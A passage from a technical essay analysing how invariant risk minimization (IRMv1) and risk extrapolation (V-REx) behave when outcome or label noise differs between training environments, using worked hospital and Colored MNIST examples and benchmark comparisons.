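The causal predictor has a large regret above because it is compared with predictors that use the prescription. Its regret would be zero in both hospitals if it were compared with predictors that use only the dose. The researcher doesn't know that the dose is the cause, but can let the baseline depend on the predictor under test.

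The smallest such class contains only multiples of the predictor itself. For a predictor f, the risk of wf is

$$R_e(wf) = E_e[Y^2] - 2w\,E_e[fY] + w^2 E_e[f^2],$$

which is lowest at w = E_e[fY]/E_e[f²], where it equals E_e[Y²] − (E_e[fY])²/E_e[f²]. Subtracting this from the risk at w = 1 gives the rescaling regret,

$$E_e[f^2] - 2E_e[fY] + \frac{(E_e[fY])^2}{E_e[f^2]} = \frac{\big(E_e[f(f-Y)]\big)^2}{E_e[f^2]}.$$

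The gradient in IRMv1 is G_e = 2E_e[f(f − Y)], so the regret equals G_e²/(4E_e[f²]). If we correct the risks in V-REx for noise by subtracting the part that rescaling the predictor could not have removed, we therefore get the IRMv1 penalty, apart from the factor 4E_e[f²]. As with IRMv1, the causal predictor's score does not depend on the outcome noise.

One step of V-REx has to go as well. It penalizes the variance of the scores, and equal regrets are not enough. A predictor with weights of about 0.30 on the dose and 0.70 on the prescription has a rescaling regret of 0.038 in both hospitals. The variance of its regrets is zero, and its average risk is 0.72, compared with 2.5 for the causal predictor. A penalty on the variance would keep this predictor and reject the causal one. The regrets have to be zero, not just equal, so the penalty must add them up:

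$$J(f) = \sum_e R_e(f) + \gamma \sum_e \frac{\big(E_e[f(f-Y)]\big)^2}{E_e[f^2]}.$$

This option doesn't exist with raw risks, because no predictor has zero risk when the outcome is noisy, so V-REx had to compare hospitals with each other. Regret has a natural zero, so each hospital's regret can be compared with zero separately.

In the example, the causal predictor wins once γ exceeds roughly 60, compared with about 7 for IRMv1. Most of the gap comes from units, because the factor 4E_e[f²] lies between about 7 and 14 for the competing predictors. But the factor also changes the behaviour near zero, where IRMv1's penalty almost vanishes. For f = 0.01 X1, that penalty is 0.0004 per hospital, whereas the rescaling regret is 0.98, nearly all of the variance that the dose could explain. For any multiple aX1 with a ≠ 0, the regret is (1 − a)², which falls steadily as a approaches 1. Dividing by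 E_e[f²] therefore removes one reason why training with IRMv1 can get stuck at the zero predictor. However, the resulting penalty jumps at f = 0 and can push a very small predictor toward a combination of inputs that barely correlates with the outcome. This evidence is not enough to recommend the division as an improvement.

The corrected penalty also makes IRMv1's mistakes, because for any nonzero predictor the gradient is zero exactly when the rescaling regret is zero. For example, when physicians prescribe very consistently (Var(N2) = 0.16), X2 − 0.2 X1 has no rescaling regret in either hospital, so the corrected penalty accepts it.

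Expanding the baseline class to include every function of the inputs that the predictor uses fixes this case. The causal predictor still has zero regret, because no function of the dose predicts better than the expected reading. X2 − 0.2 X1 now has positive regret, because another combination of the same two inputs predicts better in each hospital. The adversarial penalty of Gu and colleagues is half the sum of these regrets, because each regret equals the average squared gap between the prediction and the expected outcome given the same inputs.

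The size of the baseline class therefore determines which predictors pass the corrected penalty. If the class contains only multiples of the predictor, some wrong predictors pass. If it contains all functions of the predictor's own inputs, the causal predictor passes and many more wrong ones fail. If it also contains functions of inputs that the predictor leaves out, the causal predictor fails too, because the baseline can use the prescription.

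### Predicting the noise as well

All these corrections keep a predictor that outputs a single number. Another possibility is to predict a whole distribution, so that the model can state that readings in some cases are more uncertain. The usual loss is then the log score, the negative log of the density that the forecast gave to the observed outcome. For a normal forecast with mean m and variance v, it is

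$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi v) + \frac{(Y-m)^2}{2v}.$$

The second term divides the squared error by the predicted variance. The first term prevents the model from making this ratio small simply by predicting a very large variance.

The log score penalizes errors more evenly across noisy and quiet environments. Suppose a forecast has the right variance, but its mean is wrong by half a standard deviation of the noise. Under squared error, the penalty for this mistake is 0.25 in hospital A and 1 in hospital B. Under the log score, it is 0.125 in both. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) defines *local scale invariance* as the property that a small error in location and spread, proportional to the true spread, changes the score by the same amount whatever that spread is. The paper proves that the log score has this property. Squared error and absolute error lack it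 because the penalty grows with the variance under squared error and with the standard deviation under absolute error.

So the log score makes the cost of *mistakes* comparable. The score itself still depends on the noise. A forecast with exactly the right distribution has an average log score of

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma_e^2) + \tfrac12,$$

which is 0.69 higher in B than in A. Even a model that knows everything about how the reading arises from the dose, including each hospital's noise level, has unequal scores.

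If the model fits a separate variance for each hospital, V-REx with log scores again wrongly selects the effect-only predictor when the penalty on the variance of scores across hospitals is large. The best fitted variance for each hospital is the predictor's risk there, R_e(f), so the average log score is half the logarithm of R_e(f) plus a constant. The scores are therefore equal exactly when the risks are equal. Without the penalty, minimizing the average log score gives the prescription a weight of about 0.69, close to ERM's 0.71.

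Henzi, Shen and colleagues (2023) study invariance for this kind of forecast in *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction*. They show that when shifts are arbitrary, in general no probabilistic prediction has the same expected score under all of them, in contrast to point prediction. They then ask which scoring rules and restricted shifts make equal expected scores possible, using a linear model with normal noise whose variance depends on the inputs.

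The shifts between environments that a risk penalty can tolerate depend on the scoring rule. Suppose both hospitals have the same device, and the logarithm of the noise variance equals the patient's age on a standardized scale. The correct forecast's average log score then depends on the patients only through their average age. If B's patients have the same average age as A's but twice the standard deviation, the average log score is the same in both hospitals. If age is also normally distributed, the average squared error rises from 1.65 in A to 7.39 in B, because the oldest patients have extremely noisy readings. A penalty on log scores would therefore accept the correct forecast, while ordinary V-REx would reject the correct mean. But if B's patients are older on average by one standard deviation of A's ages, the log scores differ by 0.5, and the penalty on log scores rejects the correct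 forecast too. Weighted risk invariance, which compares similar patients, would not require the average ages to match.

Hospitals A and B fall outside any such restriction, because their noise differs between patients with the same dose and age. A new patient's file doesn't show how precise the device is, so we have to choose a spread for forecasts at an unknown hospital. If we use the causal mean and the average noise variance of 2.5, the 90% prediction interval is centred correctly in both hospitals but contains 99% of the readings in A and only 81% in B.

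## What changes in classification and in deep networks?

Unequal noise in hospitals A and B is not a problem for IRM because a worse device leaves the expected reading at a given dose unchanged. When the outcome is yes-or-no, however, unequal noise can change this conditional mean. Suppose the outcome is a diagnosis coded 0 or 1, and clerks enter the wrong code for 10% of patients at one hospital and 25% at another. Among patients who have the disease, the recorded code then averages 0.90 at the first hospital and 0.75 at the second.

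The mean p of a 0/1 outcome determines its distribution, including its variance, p(1 − p). For such outcomes, mean invariance and full-distribution invariance are therefore the same assumption, so IRM has no advantage from requiring only mean invariance. The more likely class stays the same in every environment as long as fewer than half the codes are wrong. But checking only the more likely class would not expose an unstable feature, because color also indicates that class in both training environments of Colored MNIST.

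### What the two penalties measure

Take one binary feature that agrees with the label at rate aₑ in environment e. A predictor gives probability q to the class that the feature indicates, and z = log(q/(1 − q)) is the corresponding log-odds. The log loss is −log q when the feature agrees with the label and −log(1 − q) when it doesn't, so the risk is

$$R_e = -\log(1-q) - a_e z.$$

Only the second term depends on the environment. The V-REx penalty is therefore

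$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = z^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a).$$

For IRMv1, multiply the log-odds by w and differentiate the risk at w = 1. The gradient is z(q − aₑ). Squaring it and averaging over environments, with ā for the mean rate, gives

$$\text{mean of } G_e^2 = z^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a) + z^2 (q - \bar a)^2.$$

The IRMv1 penalty is the V-REx penalty plus a term that is zero when q equals the mean rate. If the feature is equally reliable in every environment, Var(a) is zero and the IRMv1 penalty is zero at q = a. If its reliability differs between environments, both penalties are zero only at q = 1/2, where the predictor ignores the feature. A large enough penalty weight therefore makes either method ignore the feature, even when it is the true cause.

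*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains a small example with the same outcome. An input takes three values, and the label's frequency changes between environments for only one of them. V-REx and IRM both aim to predict one half at that value, while ERM predicts the pooled frequency.

### Shape against color

In the original Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are wrong in each training environment. Suppose instead that 10% are wrong in one and 25% in the other, regardless of digit, unlike in the version by Wong and colleagues. Shape then agrees with the label at rates of 0.90 and 0.75. Suppose also that color agrees at rates of 0.90 and 0.80, and that q is the mean of the two rates for each feature.

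| | Shape | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the two environments | 0.90, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| Mean rate (q) | 0.825 | 0.85 |
| Log-odds (z) | 1.55 | 1.73 |
| Average log loss | 0.464 | 0.423 |
| Either penalty | 0.0135 | 0.0075 |

Color has the lower average loss and the lower value of both penalties. Letting q vary doesn't remove its overall advantage. At any q above one half, color has the lower average loss and the lower V-REx penalty, so its V-REx objective is lower at every penalty weight. For IRMv1, which predictor has the lower penalty depends on q, but the best color predictor still has the lower objective at every weight.

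Smaller differences in the flip rate can also make the methods prefer color. Suppose the rates are 20% and 30%, which keeps the original average of 25%. Shape's reliability then varies exactly as much as color's, and since color is more reliable on average, V-REx again prefers color at every penalty weight. IRMv1 prefers shape only when γ is between about 32 and 44. Below that range, it prefers color because color gives a lower average loss. Above it, the best predictor of either kind has q close to one half, and color is again slightly better. IRM therefore keeps a little of its advantage, but a researcher would have to choose a penalty weight in this narrow range without knowing where it is. With a very large penalty, both methods switch to color once the flip rates, centered on 25%, differ by more than about 7 percentage points.

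A real classifier can use both cues at once. Suppose shape is right 90% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other, color is right 80% and 90% of the time respectively, and the two cues err independently. ERM gives shape a log-odds weight of 1.63 and color a weight of 1.81. V-REx with a large penalty changes these to 1.53 and 1.88, which makes the two risks equal. IRMv1 hardly changes the ERM solution at any penalty weight, because a predictor almost identical to that solution has zero gradient in both environments. All three classifiers follow color whenever the cues disagree, and would be right only 10% of the time in the original test environment.

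### When the network memorizes its labels

The calculations so far treat wrong labels as irreducible noise. But a deep network can reduce the error they cause, at least on the training data, by memorizing the mislabeled examples.

Krueger and colleagues show that training with ERM for long enough on Colored MNIST brings both the V-REx and the IRMv1 penalty close to zero, even though neither is in the ERM objective. The network fits nearly every training example, so the losses are tiny in both environments, and their differences and gradients are usually tiny too. For example, if the average losses have fallen to 0.001 and 0.002, the V-REx penalty is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. At γ = 10,000, this adds 0.0025 to the objective, whereas the color predictor in the table would add 75.

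Once the network has memorized the flipped labels, the noisier environment no longer has a higher training risk, so V-REx stops penalizing reliance on shape. But it also stops penalizing reliance on color, so nothing pushes the network toward the stable feature.

The timing of the penalty therefore matters. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the best results came from raising the penalty weight sharply after about 100 passes through the data. Raising it before the network had learned any predictive features pushed the network toward a constant output. If they waited until the network had memorized the training data, little difference in training risk remained for the penalty to reduce. Raising the weight exponentially did significantly worse than raising it sharply.

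Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when accuracy on the training examples starts to exceed accuracy on held-out ones, a signal that needs only the training environments. The signal is clear on Colored MNIST, where color predicts the correct label for 85% of the training digits on average and shape for 75%, so the network can't exceed 85% training accuracy without memorizing. They found this rule by looking at training runs on Colored MNIST alone, and say that it needs testing on another task.

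The rule would not help with unequal flip rates, because it applies the penalty just before memorization, when the risks still fully reflect the difference in noise.

### The control tasks

One set of experiments seems to contradict the earlier results. Krueger and colleagues trained agents on simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM. They note that the noise varies in these tasks because both the environment and the agent's policy are random, which should favor IRM. In their view, V-REx's robustness to shifts in the inputs outweighed this disadvantage.

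They changed the tasks so that the agent observed its state with added noise, along with a clean copy of one or two state variables multiplied by a factor η. In the two training environments η was 1 and 2, and in the test environment it was 3. While learning to act, the agent also learned to predict its next three rewards. Within one environment, the clean copy predicts reward better than the noisy state does, but its relation to reward changes with η. The researchers chose the penalty settings on a separate task, balancing a pole on a cart, and averaged 10 runs on each of two other tasks.

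This is a fair test of whether V-REx helps with an unstable feature. It provides little evidence about unequal outcome noise, because nobody measured the reward noise in either training environment. The environments differ by design only in η, so the reward noise may vary with the input rather than across environments.

A linear version of the task doesn't predict V-REx's advantage. Let the reward equal a state variable s with variance 1, and let the agent observe s plus noise of variance 1, along with a scaled copy, ηs. With only two training values of η, a predictor can have equal risks by undershooting at one and overshooting by the same amount at the other. V-REx with a large penalty gives the noisy observation a weight of 0.1 and the copy 0.6, for a risk of 0.10 in both training environments. At η = 3 its risk is 0.82, compared with 0.54 for ERM and 0.50 for the best predictor that ignores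 the copy. The advantage in the real tasks must come from something this model leaves out. The network might infer η by comparing the copy with the noisy state, or the agents might visit different states during training.

### Near-ties on the image benchmarks

The methods have similar accuracy on standard image benchmarks. The table gives accuracies in percent from two papers that used DomainBed, a common test suite for this kind of problem. Wong and colleagues trained every method on the same fixed image features, taken from a network trained with ERM.

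| Source | Benchmark | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| | VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| | PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| | OfficeHome | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Wong and colleagues | VLCS | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| | PACS | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| | OfficeHome | 64.5 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| | TerraIncognita | 51.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| | DomainNet | 33.5 | 22.7 | 26.6 |

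V-REx does not fall behind IRM here, but this doesn't settle whether unequal noise is a serious problem in practice, because we don't know whether these benchmarks contain the conditions for failure. The failure needs both label noise that differs between training environments and an unstable feature that looks steady in training but changes at test time, and neither paper measures label noise by environment. Wong and colleagues remark that V-REx may do well on datasets that satisfy its assumption about noise, which is plausible but also untested.

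Lower accuracy in one environment is not evidence that its labels are noisier. In an earlier experiment by Krueger and colleagues on PACS, V-REx reached 90% accuracy on photographs and 60% on sketches when each was held out of training. Most people could name the object in a sketch, so the gap probably reflects what the network had learned rather than wrong labels.

Tuning can also hide a failure. In that PACS experiment, the researchers used the penalty weight that had worked best on VLCS, which was 0.1 for both IRM and V-REx. Even if the training risks had a variance of 0.05, the penalty would add only 0.005 to the V-REx objective. At this weight V-REx is nearly ERM, so the penalty can't help or harm much.

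Similar scores can hide a large difference between methods. On Colored MNIST, V-REx can reach about 69% accuracy in the environment where the correlation between color and label reverses, against 17% for ERM, yet the three methods are within 0.3 points of each other under the DomainBed procedure. For that comparison, Krueger and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, where color predicts the label better than digit shape does. This favors settings that leave the penalty ineffective.

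DomainNet is the only clear exception to the near-ties, with V-REx 7 points behind ERM. Unequal noise explains at most part of this gap. V-REx may do worse because it makes equally bad predictions across environments when some are inherently harder, but IRM, which doesn't compare risks, is 11 points behind ERM.

Years of financial data are a more natural place to look for unequal predictability than image collections. Krueger and colleagues used 37 financial indicators for several thousand companies to predict whether each company's value would rise in the following year, with the years 2014 to 2018 as environments. Average accuracy was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for V-REx, with error bars of about 5 points. IRM and V-REx made almost the same predictions, but accuracy was so close to chance that the methods had little room to differ.

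### What V-REx does early in training

What a network learns first often shapes what it learns later. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) analyze this early stage using Landau theory from physics. The theory describes how order appears in a magnet as the temperature crosses a threshold. It uses only low powers of the magnetization because the magnetization is still small at that point. Wang, He and Cui treat the weight on a feature in the same way.

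Let a predictor use one feature X with weight β. With half the squared error as the loss, its risk is

$$R_e = L_e - c_e\beta + \tfrac12 q_e\beta^2,$$

where Lₑ is the *baseline loss*, the loss of always predicting zero, cₑ = Eₑ[XY] measures the feature's correlation with the outcome, and qₑ = Eₑ[X²]. The variance over environments is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(L) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,c)\,\beta + \big[\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Cov}(L,q)\big]\beta^2 - \cdots$$

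While β is small, the term with Cov(L, c) matters most. If this covariance is positive, the feature correlates more strongly with the outcome in environments with higher baseline loss. Using the feature then lowers the risk most where it is highest, which narrows the differences in risk, so V-REx encourages the network to learn it. If the covariance is negative, V-REx discourages the network from learning a feature that correlates positively with the outcome.

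In a simple network the weight is a product of two parameters, β = wθ, and weight decay of strength μ pulls both toward zero. A feature then grows from a small start only if its pull is strong enough to overcome the decay. If the objective is the average risk plus λ times the variance, the condition is

$$\big|\,\bar c + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,c)\,\big| > \mu.$$

The baseline loss, half the variance of the reading, is 1 in hospital A and 2.5 in hospital B. The dose has c = 1 in both hospitals, so its covariance with the baseline loss is zero and the formula gives a pull of 1 for every λ. The prescription has c = 2 in A and 5 in B, because it reflects the outcome noise. Its covariance with the baseline loss is 1.125, so its pull is 3.5 + 2.25λ. V-REx therefore strengthens the pull toward the prescription, which is the effect, from the first training step and leaves the pull toward the dose,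 which is the cause, unchanged.

If only the noise in the prescription varied between the hospitals, which is the case V-REx handles well, the baseline losses would be equal and both covariances would be zero. V-REx would then not affect the start of learning, and would act on the prescription only as the weight on the prescription grew.

This mechanism mostly disappears in classification with log loss. A network that starts with log-odds near zero has a loss of log 2 on every example, whatever its label, so the baseline is the same in every environment and the covariance is zero. The leading term is then proportional to β² times the variance of the feature's correlation with the label, which is the small-weight version of the penalty z²Var(a) above. Unequal flips therefore hold shape back as its weight grows, but they don't push the network toward color at the start. The baseline losses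 could differ again if class proportions varied across environments and the network fitted its intercept first.

Wang, He and Cui derive the covariance term but don't test it, because all their experiments keep the baseline losses equal. Their results on other terms agree well with the theory. The experiment closest to Colored MNIST puts a bright marker in the corner of some digits, in place of color, and reverses the marker's relation to the label at test time. In every environment, 25% of the labels are wrong. The researchers measure performance by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

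When all four training environments contained the same digit images with the same flipped labels, V-REx at λ = 30,000 reduced the network's response to the marker to 0.6% of its value under ERM, and the AUC in the test environments rose from 0.215 to 0.735. V-REx helped much less when the environments contained different images, matched by digit and with the same flip rate. At λ = 1,000, the response to the marker was 9% of its value under ERM, and the test AUC was 0.545. Each environment also had only a quarter as many images, which may explain part of the weaker result. Even so, V-REx seems sensitive to small differences between environments in how well the stable feature predicts the label, and unequal flip rates would add a larger difference.

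*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also holds outcome noise fixed in a synthetic test. The stable feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in every environment, and only the unstable feature's agreement and the noise in the features change. Their method gives more weight to the hardest examples within each environment, which is risky when some labels are wrong, since a mislabeled example is hard for any correct model. They report that, in separate experiments with corrupted training data, the method put less excess weight on the corrupted examples than simpler rules did.

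A direct test would need only a small change to Colored MNIST, with 10% of the labels flipped in one training environment and 25% in the other. With the color rates in the table, the single-cue calculation predicts that V-REx and IRMv1 would both favor color at every penalty weight, provided the penalty acts before the network memorizes the flipped labels.
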